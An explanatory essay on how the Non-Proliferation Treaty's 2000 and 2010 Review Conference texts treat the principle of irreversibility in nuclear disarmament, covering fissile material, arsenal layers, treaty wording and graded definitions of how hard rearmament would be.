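# What "Irreversible" Means in Nuclear Disarmament Commitments

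## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the parts of a nuclear arsenal

Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament is the principle that a state giving up nuclear weapons should do so in a way that is hard to undo. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) endorsed it in 2000 and again in 2010 but did not define it, and governments use the term in different ways. *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty* (2021), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for the other parties, notes that the word does not appear in the treaty.

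At least four things can make a reduction hard to undo. The first is physical irreversibility, where the state has altered or destroyed weapons, material or factories so that reversal would be slow or expensive. The second is legal irreversibility, where reversal would breach a binding obligation that the state has no easy right to leave. The third is institutional irreversibility, where the organisations, skills and budgets behind the weapons no longer exist. The fourth is political irreversibility, where leaders and publics no longer want the weapons or expect serious consequences for having them. This division is an analytic tool, and others divide the subject differently. Norway and the United Kingdom write of legal, physical and political steps. *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, a brief by Mayhew and Sokov from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation,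 refers to technical, legal, political and normative measures.

### The treaty's two classes of state

The treaty dates from 1968, took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also possess nuclear weapons but do not meet the definition.

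Under the treaty, nuclear-weapon states must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Non-nuclear-weapon states must not receive or make nuclear weapons, and they must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, though each has accepted some voluntarily, as the UK government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* explains.

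In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got two things. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with the ban on weapons. Article VI obliges every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to bring about nuclear disarmament. It also obliges them to pursue negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover all weapons, not only nuclear ones.

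How much article VI requires is disputed. On its face, the duty is to negotiate, and the UK government stresses that the treaty sets no timetable. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, takes a stricter view in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), citing the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion that the negotiations must lead to disarmament. Even on the stricter reading, the article does not specify what a state must do to a warhead before it counts as eliminated, or whether the state may keep the means to build another.

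### How a Review Conference works

The parties fill such gaps, when they can, at Review Conferences. The treaty provided for one conference five years after it took effect and allowed a majority of the parties to call further ones at five-year intervals. It sets no voting rule for these conferences. By custom, a final document needs consensus, which Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) describes as unanimous approval. The president of the conference circulates a draft, revises it in response to objections, and finally judges whether anyone will still oppose it.

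Because the review conference adopts texts by consensus, a text can fail without a vote. In May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his last draft forward for adoption. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), he told reporters that no single state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was no consensus. Vague wording makes consensus easier to reach, since a party that dislikes the strong reading of a phrase can accept the weak one. That advantage alone does not prove that anyone chose a vague phrase on purpose.

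Of the eleven Review Conferences held so far, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 adopted final documents by consensus. The 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely, though a party may still withdraw, but it did not agree on a final document reviewing the treaty's operation. The other six, in 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026, also ended without a consensus final document. The last three failures had little to do with irreversibility. In 2015, as Flatoff and Kimball recount, the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and in 2026 a sentence about Iran was a main obstacle. The failures still affect irreversibility because the 2010 wording remains the latest that all the parties have accepted, and the next conference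 is not until 2031.

### Uranium and plutonium

The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty lists as goals an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of existing stockpiles, and the elimination of the weapons and their means of delivery from national arsenals. A state can carry out one of these tasks without the others.

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a weapon. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of the lighter uranium-235, and a weapon needs a much higher proportion of uranium-235. Enrichment plants, nearly all of which now use gas centrifuges, raise that proportion. Uranium is low-enriched if it contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium is highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapon-grade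 uranium is typically enriched to 90 per cent or more.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Weapon-grade plutonium usually contains over 90 per cent of the isotope plutonium-239, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for plutonium in ordinary spent fuel from power reactors. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, nevertheless classes the power-reactor plutonium as usable in weapons, even those of a first-generation design.

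The civil and military nuclear industries overlap. According to Kristensen and Korda, any state that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce material for weapons. Japan, a non-nuclear-weapon state, owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than the 38.4 tonnes the United States has in weapons or available for them. All of Japan's plutonium is under safeguards or monitoring, and most of it is stored in France and the United Kingdom. Article IV of the treaty protects civil nuclear programmes. Norway and the United Kingdom see a potential conflict, because measures thorough enough to stop a disarmed state from ever rebuilding its weapons could restrict its right to nuclear energy.

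### The layers of an arsenal

The United States discloses more about its arsenal than any other nuclear-armed state, so its figures best show the layers of an arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that it has about 1,770 deployed warheads, which are on missiles in silos and submarines or at air bases where crews can quickly load them onto aircraft. About 1,930 more are intact but in storage as a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises. In this field, a hedge is a reserve of weapons or parts that lets a state undo a reduction. Together, the deployed and stored warheads make up the military stockpile of about 3,700. The military has retired roughly 1,342 more, which are still intact and awaiting dismantlement.

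In a typical modern warhead, conventional explosive crushes the pit, a shaped core usually made of plutonium, until a chain reaction runs through it. The energy from this first stage sets off a second stage, called the secondary. A state that takes a warhead apart may keep both the pit and the secondary. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that roughly 20,000 pits from dismantled American warheads, and perhaps as many as 4,000 secondaries, are stored at plants in Texas and Tennessee. That is about four stored pits for every intact warhead in the country. States also hold fissile material outside these finished parts. The United States has a total of 361 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them.

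Delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads to their targets, are a separate part of a nuclear arsenal. Arms control treaties have mostly dealt with delivery vehicles rather than warheads or fissile material because, as Mayhew and Sokov explain, negotiators found it easier to devise counting rules for them. Missiles and bombers are large enough for inspectors or satellites to find. A treaty that covers only delivery vehicles can remove a missile but leave its warhead in storage.

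A nuclear arsenal also includes enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, reprocessing plants, and the factories that shape the parts and assemble warheads. Some of these have long been idle. The United States stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1988 and highly enriched uranium in 1992. Others are also needed for disarmament. The United States assembles all its warheads at the Pantex Plant in Texas and also dismantles them there, so closing it would stop both.

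All of these plants need skilled workers. The US Department of Energy lists the availability of qualified personnel as one of the factors that determine how fast weapons can be dismantled, and it also affects how fast they can be built. Mayhew and Sokov use the term "echoes" for the people and industry that remain after a weapons programme ends. After the Soviet collapse, and after South Africa unilaterally gave up its weapons, there were extensive efforts to find other work for the people and other uses for the industry.

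### From the missile to the reactor

The mildest step a state can take with a deployed warhead is to remove it from its missile and store it. The warhead does not change, and crews can load it again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that the two countries could now add several hundred warheads from their reserves to their deployed forces. Retiring a warhead goes a little further. In the United States, custody passes from the Department of Defense to the Department of Energy, but the warhead stays intact while it waits to be dismantled.

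Dismantlement is the first step that takes the weapon apart. Technicians separate the fissile components from the high explosive and other parts. The parts may then be stored, tested, disassembled further or reused. For example, the new B61-12 bomb contains a modified version of the nuclear package from an older bomb, the B61-4. Dismantlement can therefore supply parts for a modernisation programme. Dismantlement is also slow. The United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023, and it took about 15 years to dismantle its 400 W84 warheads.

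Disposition means turning fissile material no longer wanted for weapons into a form that is hard to use in weapons again. Highly enriched uranium is diluted, or downblended, by mixing it with uranium that contains little uranium-235 until the blend is low-enriched and fit for a power reactor. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium in this way and sold the product to the United States for its power stations. Mayhew and Sokov argue that the process became irreversible when a reactor used the fuel, not when the uranium was diluted. Plutonium has proved harder to dispose of. In 2000 the two countries agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each, but they disagreed over which methods were truly irreversible, and the agreement was suspended in 2016 with the dispute unresolved. Norway and the United Kingdom concede that in many cases disposition makes recovery harder, slower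 and more expensive, but not impossible.

### Reducing arms and disarming

Arms reduction leaves a state with fewer weapons, or fewer ready for use, while disarmament in the strict sense leaves it with none. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world's total fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, with most of the decline in the 1990s. Despite these reductions, none of the five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed.

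Whether the number of warheads is rising or falling depends on whether retired warheads are counted. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. However, Kristensen and Korda estimate that the combined military stockpiles of the nine nuclear-armed states held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, some 130 more than a year earlier. Diplomats often use "disarmament" for the whole process, including partial cuts, which makes it easy to confuse making a cut hard to reverse with making it hard to rearm once all nuclear weapons are gone. Norway and the United Kingdom treat these as separate aims and warn that the first does not necessarily lead to the second.

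Suppose two nuclear-weapon states each announce a cut of 1,000 warheads. One takes the warheads off its missiles and moves them to guarded storage, while the other dismantles them and dilutes their uranium into reactor fuel. Both states have done what they announced, and each has 1,000 fewer deployed warheads.

The state that stored its warheads can reverse its cut by putting them back on its missiles. The state that dismantled its warheads has to make new ones, and how long that takes depends on what else it kept. If each warhead contained 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity" for accounting and not a real design figure, the state has diluted 25 tonnes from 1,000 warheads. A state with a stock as large as the American one would then still have more than 300 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. If the warheads had plutonium pits, diluting the uranium did not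 affect them, and they may be stored separately. The missiles, the assembly plant and its staff may all still be in place, and neither state has promised not to replace what it gave up.

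## What the 2000 and 2010 texts say about irreversibility

### The term before 2000

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty took up the word "irreversibility" in 2000, but the United States and Russia had been using it between themselves since 1994. At a summit in Moscow on 14 January of that year, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to set up a joint working group. In their *Joint Statement on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, they asked the group to consider whether to offer all their nuclear material for IAEA safeguards, except at facilities of direct importance to national security, and how to ensure "the transparency and irreversibility of the process of reduction of nuclear weapons".

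That phrase could cover every part of an arsenal, but the presidents asked for particular attention to the material that disarmament released and to ways of keeping it out of new weapons. Bukharin and Luongo (1999), in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, likewise explain that the two governments designed the initiative largely to prevent the recycling of fissile material from eliminated warheads. In practice, then, a reduction was irreversible if the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that left the weapons programme did not return to it.

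The two governments set up the Joint Working Group on Safeguards, Transparency and Irreversibility in May 1994 and gave it five tasks:

- an agreement allowing them to exchange classified information, which American law required
- an exchange of data on their stocks of warheads and fissile material
- spot checks on the fissile material each side declared
- "mutual reciprocal inspections", in which experts would measure the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it held an object with the material, shape and mass of a warhead component
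- a "limited chain of custody", in which tags and seals would track warheads into a dismantlement plant and material out of it, without anyone watching the disassembly.

In September 1994 the presidents told the group to pursue further measures by March 1995, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994). In May 1995, in their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995), published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, they pledged not to make weapons from newly produced fissile material, from civil material, or from material that came out of eliminated weapons and was "excess to national security requirements". Because the last pledge covered only excess material, a government could dismantle a warhead, decide that national security still required its pit, and reuse it without breaking the pledge.

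The initiative collapsed in autumn 1995, when the Russian government stopped all the talks after an internal review. By then experts from both sides had demonstrated promising ways to measure sealed containers but had not agreed on what to measure. The negotiations on exchanging classified information had also become an obstacle. Bukharin and Luongo report several explanations from participants and observers: the approaching Russian presidential election, poor coordination between Russian agencies, the atomic energy ministry's lack of interest, resistance from the Federal Security Service, and inconsistent attention from senior officials in Washington. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the two countries had carried out neither the data exchange nor the monitoring of each other's storage sites.

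At Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin gave "irreversibility" a wider meaning. They agreed that a future treaty, START III, would include the destruction of strategic warheads, to promote "the irreversibility of deep reductions" and prevent a rapid increase in warhead numbers. The two countries never concluded START III, but before the 2000 Review Conference they had used the word both for keeping surplus material out of weapons and for destroying warheads.

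### Step 5 of the 2000 document

The 2000 conference closed more than 24 hours late, after several late-night sessions (Johnson, *Successful Conference*, 2000). Its president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, called the result "a delicate, hard-won compromise" (Johnson, *The 2000 NPT Review Conference*, 2000). The 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) contains thirteen "practical steps" for implementing article VI, the treaty's disarmament article. Step 5 concerns irreversibility.

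The final document does not record who proposed step 5. The committee report from the 2000 NPT Review Conference (2000) lists the papers before the disarmament committee, including ones from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and from the European Union. The term probably came from American and Russian arms control, where Mayhew and Sokov place its first practical use. However, Norway and the United Kingdom note that governments also discussed irreversibility in the 1990s in connection with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without the earlier drafts, it is hard to tell whether step 5 was vague from the start or lost detail during negotiations.

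The step is one short phrase, in which the parties agreed that the "principle of irreversibility" is "to apply to" both "nuclear disarmament" and "nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures".

In the 2000 and 2010 texts, the parties called irreversibility a "principle" but did not set a rule that would let a state or its critics check whether the state had complied, such as a requirement to dismantle a retired warhead within five years. A principle is something to take into account, and the parties did not specify how much weight this one should carry against cost or military need. They also did not say what makes a measure irreversible.

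Step 5 uses the phrase "to apply" without identifying who must act. The grammar alone proves little, because most of the thirteen steps are phrased this way. But the parties did name who was responsible in other steps. Steps 6, 9 and 10 concern action by the nuclear-weapon states, and in step 12 the parties called for regular reports from all parties. Step 5 also has no target date, though the parties included one in step 3, where they urged the start of talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, with a view to finishing within five years.

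The last part of the phrase, on "measures", is very broad. "Other related" arms control could include limits on missile defences, since step 7 called for preserving the American-Russian treaty on them. In *Giving greater effect to the principle of irreversibility*, a 2013 working paper for the other parties, Switzerland argued that the principle applies to nuclear doctrine, meaning a state's policy on when it would use its weapons, and to the modernisation of nuclear forces, as well as to the number of weapons.

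Step 5 does not rule out the Swiss reading, but that reading is difficult to apply. The measures in step 9 include lowering the readiness of nuclear forces and giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy. A government can undo either by changing its orders or its policy. If the principle applied fully to every measure, a government could not take these modest steps until it found a way to make them permanent. The principle must therefore apply more strictly to some measures than to others, and the parties did not say which.

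### Surplus material in the 2000 document

The 2000 document is more specific about fissile material. In one paragraph on article VI, the conference welcomed the efforts of "several States" to make disarmament measures irreversible, "in particular" through the verification, management and disposition of material that they had declared excess to military purposes. This is the closest the document comes to explaining the term, and it follows the American and Russian usage of 1994. The words "in particular" allow for other methods, but the paragraph does not mention any. The conference only welcomed what some states were already doing and did not ask other states to do anything.

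Two further paragraphs, one on safeguards and one on converting material to peaceful uses, are almost identical. In both, the conference underlined the importance of internationally verifying material that a nuclear-weapon state had designated as no longer required by its military and had "irreversibly transferred to peaceful purposes". Taken literally, this wording means that a transfer is irreversible before inspectors verify it, but the conference did not explain what would make it so. In the safeguards paragraph, it added that states should place designated material under verification "as soon as practicable".

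Under step 10, all the nuclear-weapon states are to arrange to put their surplus fissile material under international verification and then dispose of it for peaceful purposes, so that it stays "permanently outside military programmes". This standard is clearer than that of step 5, although step 10 does not contain the word "irreversibility".

This standard is stricter in one respect than the 1995 American and Russian pledge, which only kept surplus material out of weapons. A state could have used surplus uranium as submarine fuel without breaking that pledge, but this standard rules that out because submarine fuel is part of a military programme. However, step 10 covers only material that the state no longer requires for military purposes. A government that wants to use uranium from its old warheads in submarines can avoid step 10 by not designating that uranium as surplus.

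The verification clause is also flexible, since a state may use the IAEA "or other relevant international verification". The United Kingdom told the other parties in *UK Statement to the 2010 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (Duncan, 2010) that it had declared 4.4 tonnes of material surplus, including 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. It put the material under the safeguards of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and made it liable to IAEA inspection. Three years after that statement, Switzerland objected that none of the British surplus was under IAEA safeguards. Both statements can be true, and the British arrangement still fits the wording of step 10.

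### The 2010 wording

The 2010 conference returned to irreversibility in two parts of its final document. In the first, which comes before the action plan, the conference notes that the nuclear-weapon states had reaffirmed their "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely, "in accordance with the principle of irreversibility". The undertaking dates from step 6 of 2000, which did not mention irreversibility. The added words tie the principle directly to the elimination of whole arsenals, which neither step 5 nor the paragraphs on fissile material had done.

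The paragraph is weaker than it first appears. Its main verb is "notes", so the conference recorded what five governments had reaffirmed and asked nothing more of them. It also gives no method or date for elimination. The qualification is missing from action 3 of the 64-point action plan, where the nuclear-weapon states commit to further reductions as part of implementing the same undertaking.

The *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan* (2010), a web page of Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), gives the plan's full wording. Under action 2, all parties "commit to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency". "Commit" is a firmer verb than any in the earlier passages on irreversibility, and the text makes clear who is committing. The commitment applies "in relation to the implementation of their treaty obligations".

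How much action 2 requires therefore depends on what the treaty obliges a state to do, which the parties dispute. If article VI is only a duty to negotiate, a government that retires 100 warheads on its own initiative is doing more than the treaty requires, and it could argue that action 2 does not govern how it retires them. If article VI is a duty to achieve disarmament, the same cut is part of carrying out that duty and action 2 covers it. Action 3 favours the second reading, because it lists unilateral measures among the ways of reducing and eliminating weapons. The dispute does not affect step 5, which applies to reduction measures whether or not the treaty requires them.

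Action 16, like step 10, deals with surplus material, but its wording is weaker. In 2000 the parties agreed on arrangements by all the nuclear-weapon states, whereas in 2010 those states "are encouraged to commit to declare, as appropriate," their surplus material to the IAEA and to place it under verification. Action 16 added the declaration to the IAEA and kept the standard of "permanently outside military programmes".

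The plan's only other mention of irreversibility is in Action 17, which encourages all states to support the creation, under the IAEA, of "appropriate legally binding verification arrangements" to ensure the "irreversible removal" of surplus material. A state can comply by supporting talks on such arrangements, without removing any material or accepting any inspector. Because the text calls only for "appropriate" arrangements, a state can also object to a particular proposal while supporting the general aim.

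Action 18 encourages all states that have not yet done so to "initiate a process towards" dismantling the plants that produce fissile material for weapons or converting them to peaceful uses. It does not mention irreversibility, even though a dismantled enrichment plant is harder to bring back than one that has only been switched off.

### Warheads, factories and the meaning of surplus

| Passage | Who should act | What it covers | Verb | Standard | Who decides what is surplus |
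|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (2000) | Not stated | Disarmament, arms control and reduction measures | "to apply" | Principle of irreversibility | Does not arise |
| Paragraph on article VI (2000) | "Several States" | Disarmament measures, especially the handling of surplus material | "welcomes" | "Irreversible" | Not stated |
| Two paragraphs on verification (2000) | Nuclear-weapon states, by implication | Surplus material already in peaceful use | "underlines" | "Irreversibly transferred" | Each nuclear-weapon state |
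| Step 10 (2000) | All nuclear-weapon states | Surplus fissile material | "to place" | "Permanently outside military programmes" | Each nuclear-weapon state |
| "Unequivocal undertaking" (2010) | Nuclear-weapon states | Total elimination of arsenals | "notes" | Principle of irreversibility | Does not arise |
| Action 2 (2010) | All parties | Carrying out treaty obligations | "commit" | Irreversibility, verifiability and transparency | Does not arise |
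| Action 16 (2010) | Nuclear-weapon states | Surplus fissile material | "encouraged to commit" | "Permanently outside military programmes" | Each nuclear-weapon state |
| Action 17 (2010) | All states | Verification of surplus material | "encouraged to support" | "Irreversible removal" | Each nuclear-weapon state |
| Action 18 (2010) | All states that have not yet done so | Plants that produce fissile material for weapons | "encouraged to initiate" | Dismantling or conversion | Does not arise |

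The parties use their firmest verb, "commit", in action 2, one of the least specific passages, where they do not define the principles they are committing to. In actions 16 and 17, where they name something that inspectors could count, they only "encourage". Step 10 comes closest to an exception, because it combines a definite object with a fairly firm verb.

Under step 10 and actions 16 and 17, each nuclear-weapon state designates its own surplus fissile material. No outside body can review the decision, and the passages set no minimum, so a state that designates nothing has no material to place under verification or remove irreversibly. In 2013, according to Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia had declared some material excess, but China and France had not. The roughly 20,000 pits that the United States stores from dismantled warheads come under action 17 only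 if Washington designates their plutonium as surplus.

None of the passages on irreversibility mentions dismantling warheads. "Nuclear disarmament" in step 5 and the "total elimination" of arsenals in the 2010 paragraph presumably include it, but neither phrase makes clear whether a state that keeps the parts has met the commitment. Clinton and Yeltsin had been more explicit at Helsinki, where they linked irreversibility to the destruction of warheads. In step 7, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for the conclusion of START III, which was meant to contain that link, but they did not state the link themselves.

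Norway and the United Kingdom point out that neither step 5 nor actions 2 and 17 connect irreversibility to the infrastructure that supports an arsenal, such as factories, although many governments make the connection in their own statements. The 2000 conference welcomed the closure and dismantling of "nuclear weapon-related facilities" by some nuclear-weapon states, and action 18 encourages similar steps, but neither passage uses the word "irreversibility". Action 18 also covers only plants that produce fissile material, so a state could follow it fully and still keep the workshops that shape pits and the plants that assemble warheads.

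### What changed between 2000 and 2010

The 2010 conference made two additions to the general principle. First, action 2 groups irreversibility with verifiability and transparency. The three are different properties. If a government lets inspectors watch its crews unload missiles and lock the warheads in storage, the step is transparent and verified, but the crews can reload the missiles later. A government could also destroy warheads in secret. That step might be irreversible, but other states would have no way to know.

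Switzerland explains why the three principles nevertheless belong together. Transparency provides a baseline, because nobody can tell whether a stock is shrinking for good without knowing how large it was. Verification can deter a state from reversing a cut, since detection may have consequences, and can confirm that the state has made reversal impossible. In Switzerland's view, transparency and verification help make disarmament last, but they do not replace physically destroying or converting the weapons.

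The combination was not entirely new. Clinton and Yeltsin had paired transparency with irreversibility in 1994, and a draft from the unsuccessful 2005 Review Conference, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy, listed both among the principles that the parties recalled. Three paragraphs of the 2000 final document had already linked irreversibility to surplus fissile material, so Norway and the United Kingdom are mistaken when they also credit the 2010 conference with the first such link in a consensus final document.

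The second addition is the explicit commitment by all parties. One could already infer this from step 5, because the thirteen steps are meant to implement article VI, which applies to all parties. Action 2 removed the doubt but did not explain how a state without nuclear weapons should apply the principle. One plausible answer is that such a state should not reverse its renunciation of nuclear weapons, for example by leaving the treaty or ending safeguards. That would make irreversibility a duty for both classes of state, which may have made it easier for the nuclear-weapon states to accept. It would also extend the term beyond its original subject, the fissile material in American and Russian warheads.

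### Whether final documents bind the parties

The treaty is legally binding, but its parties disagree about whether the final documents of its Review Conferences are too. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge this disagreement over the thirteen steps and the 64-point plan, but insist that both remain valid.

The argument that the 2000 and 2010 texts are only political commitments begins with the powers of a Review Conference. Under Article VIII of the treaty, the conferences review how the treaty operates. Changing the treaty requires a separate procedure, in which a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, must approve an amendment. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it, whereas governments do not ratify a conference's final document at all.

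The wording supports this view. In the 2000 document, the conference described the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament commitments under the treaty as "legally binding", but not the thirteen steps. Action 17 likewise treats legally binding verification arrangements as something states have yet to develop. The negotiators evidently knew how to refer to a legal obligation but did not describe their own conclusions as one.

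Those who see some legal effect in a final document can argue for it without claiming that the document is a new treaty. Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to take into account any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's interpretation or application. The parties at the conference accepted the thirteen steps by consensus and described them as steps to implement article VI. On this view, step 5 helps to settle what good faith under article VI involves, without creating a separate duty.

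A joint statement by the nuclear-weapon states to the 2010 conference gives this argument some support. In the statement, which Norway and the United Kingdom quote, the states reaffirmed their obligations under article VI and their responsibility to take "concrete and credible steps towards irreversible disarmament". They did not say that this responsibility was part of their article VI obligations.

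The disagreement is about whether the parties meant to settle what the treaty requires or only to agree on a programme of work. The answer may differ from item to item. Some of the thirteen steps are plainly tasks for their time, such as bringing START II into force, and in 2010 Duncan marked two of the thirteen as not applicable to the United Kingdom. It would be odd to read such a task as an interpretation of a 1968 treaty. Step 5 is a better candidate for an interpretation because it is general and has no end date. Action 2 is better still because it concerns how the parties carry out their treaty obligations. Actions 16, 17 and 18 are the weakest candidates because they only encourage states to act, and a state that is only encouraged has not accepted a duty.

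Agreed wording can matter in diplomacy even without legal force, because a government that wants to drop a phrase has to explain the change to the others. *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents* (Stoiber 2003) compares the documents' wording on about 40 issues over the treaty's first 30 years. Switzerland relied on such wording in 2013, when it quoted the language of 2000 and 2010 to the other parties and proposed that the next conference build on it.

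Even if step 5 and action 2 have legal effect, a breach would be hard to prove. Suppose a nuclear-weapon state retires 100 warheads, keeps them intact, and returns them to its stockpile five years later. Another party could complain that the state had ignored the principle of irreversibility. The state could reply that it had taken the principle into account and that security conditions had changed. To decide between them, a court would need to know how hard the retirement should have been to undo, and the treaty's parties have never agreed on that.

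## Irreversibility as a matter of degree

In the strictest, dictionary sense, a disarmament measure is irreversible only if nobody can ever undo it, however much time and money they have. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo began with this definition in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2011) and rejected it, and almost everyone who has written on the subject since agrees with them. They wrote the report at the Swiss foreign ministry's request for VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties.

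### Why a state can always rearm

Nuclear disarmament can be irreversible only to a degree, mainly because people will know how to make nuclear weapons long after the last warhead has gone. A disarmed state would probably also keep reactors, laboratories and engineers for its civil nuclear industry. In a background paper, the British conference organisation Wilton Park (2023) added that threats and political priorities can change quickly, so a government may decide that an earlier commitment no longer serves its interests.

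A determined state can build nuclear weapons with little to start from. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, point out that the Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years, with almost no nuclear infrastructure or prior knowledge. That was an all-out wartime effort by a rich country, and few states could match it. But a state that once had nuclear weapons would start with knowledge that the project's scientists lacked.

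Officials seem to share the specialists' view that absolute irreversibility is technically impossible. Mayhew and colleagues found this view among officials they interviewed and surveyed from three of the five nuclear-weapon states and 14 non-nuclear-weapon states. These 17 governments are a small share of the treaty's 191 parties.

The strict reading fits some objects. When a reactor splits an atom of uranium-235, nobody can put it back together, so a state that burns its weapon uranium as fuel has lost that uranium for good. But the state can still enrich more uranium and rebuild its arsenal, which is what other states worry about. Cliff and colleagues conclude that every act of disarmament is reversible, and that it may be better to speak of "unarmed" states than of disarmed ones.

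### Three graded definitions

Cliff and colleagues proposed a scale based on the "costs and difficulty" of reversal instead of a yes-or-no test. They took the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had argued that the question in environmental and health policy is how much it costs to reverse an effect, not whether it can be reversed.

Mayhew and colleagues describe five degrees of irreversibility, all for states that have already dismantled every warhead. At the lowest degree, the state has removed the fissile material from its warheads and stopped producing more for weapons. At the highest, it has abandoned its entire nuclear infrastructure and disposed of all its fissile material. They say that two of the degrees involve eliminating facilities such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, while the other three rely on close monitoring of fissile material production.

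Degrees of irreversibility depend mainly on fissile material because it is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. A state with missiles and experts would probably find it easier to rearm if it had stored pits but no assembly plant than if it had an assembly plant but no fissile material. Measures that sound drastic can be relatively easy to reverse. The steps that negotiators called "disablement" at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex were meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

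The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), in which states with and without nuclear weapons work together on inspection methods, extended the list in a 2018 discussion paper. The paper's criteria are the cost, difficulty and time involved in rebuilding a nuclear capability, and the likelihood that others would detect the attempt. Its term "adequate irreversibility" leaves open how much is adequate.

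Hassan Elbahtimy, one of the VERTIC authors, later defined irreversibility as a quality of a disarmament or arms control process that involves "limiting the capacity ...", including the capacity to rebuild parts of a weapons programme. His definition can apply while a state still has some weapons, whereas the VERTIC scale starts at zero weapons. Elbahtimy considers a government's motives as well as its factories, because factories produce weapons only when a government decides to make them.

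These definitions can rank the same two states differently. For example, one state might need three years and $20 billion to rearm and be unable to hide it, while another might need six years and $5 billion but be able to do it in secret. The first state's disarmament is more irreversible when judged by cost or the chance of detection, but the second's is more irreversible when judged by time. Anyone who applies all four of the IPNDV's criteria has to decide how much weight to give each one.

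### Confidence and feasibility

Mayhew and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, divided disarmament into nine steps. They considered how much confidence each step would give that the state will not rearm, and how feasible the step would be to agree on and verify. They use "rearming" to mean producing at least ten weapons, unless they specify otherwise. Bernstein, who had worked at two American weapons laboratories, did the technical analysis.

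| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Estimated effect on the time needed to rearm |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from missiles and aircraft, and disable these | Limited | No figure; fairly easy to reverse |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | No figure; technically easy to reverse |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Years, or months to a year if a pit factory still works |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Adds months or years |
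| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Extends it to several years |
| Dispose of weapons-usable fissile material | Significant | Adds at least two to five years |
| Destroy or disable military plants that produce fissile material | Significant | Adds about five years, or less if the state has large civil plants |
| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No figure |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones | Significant | Adds five to ten years, perhaps more |

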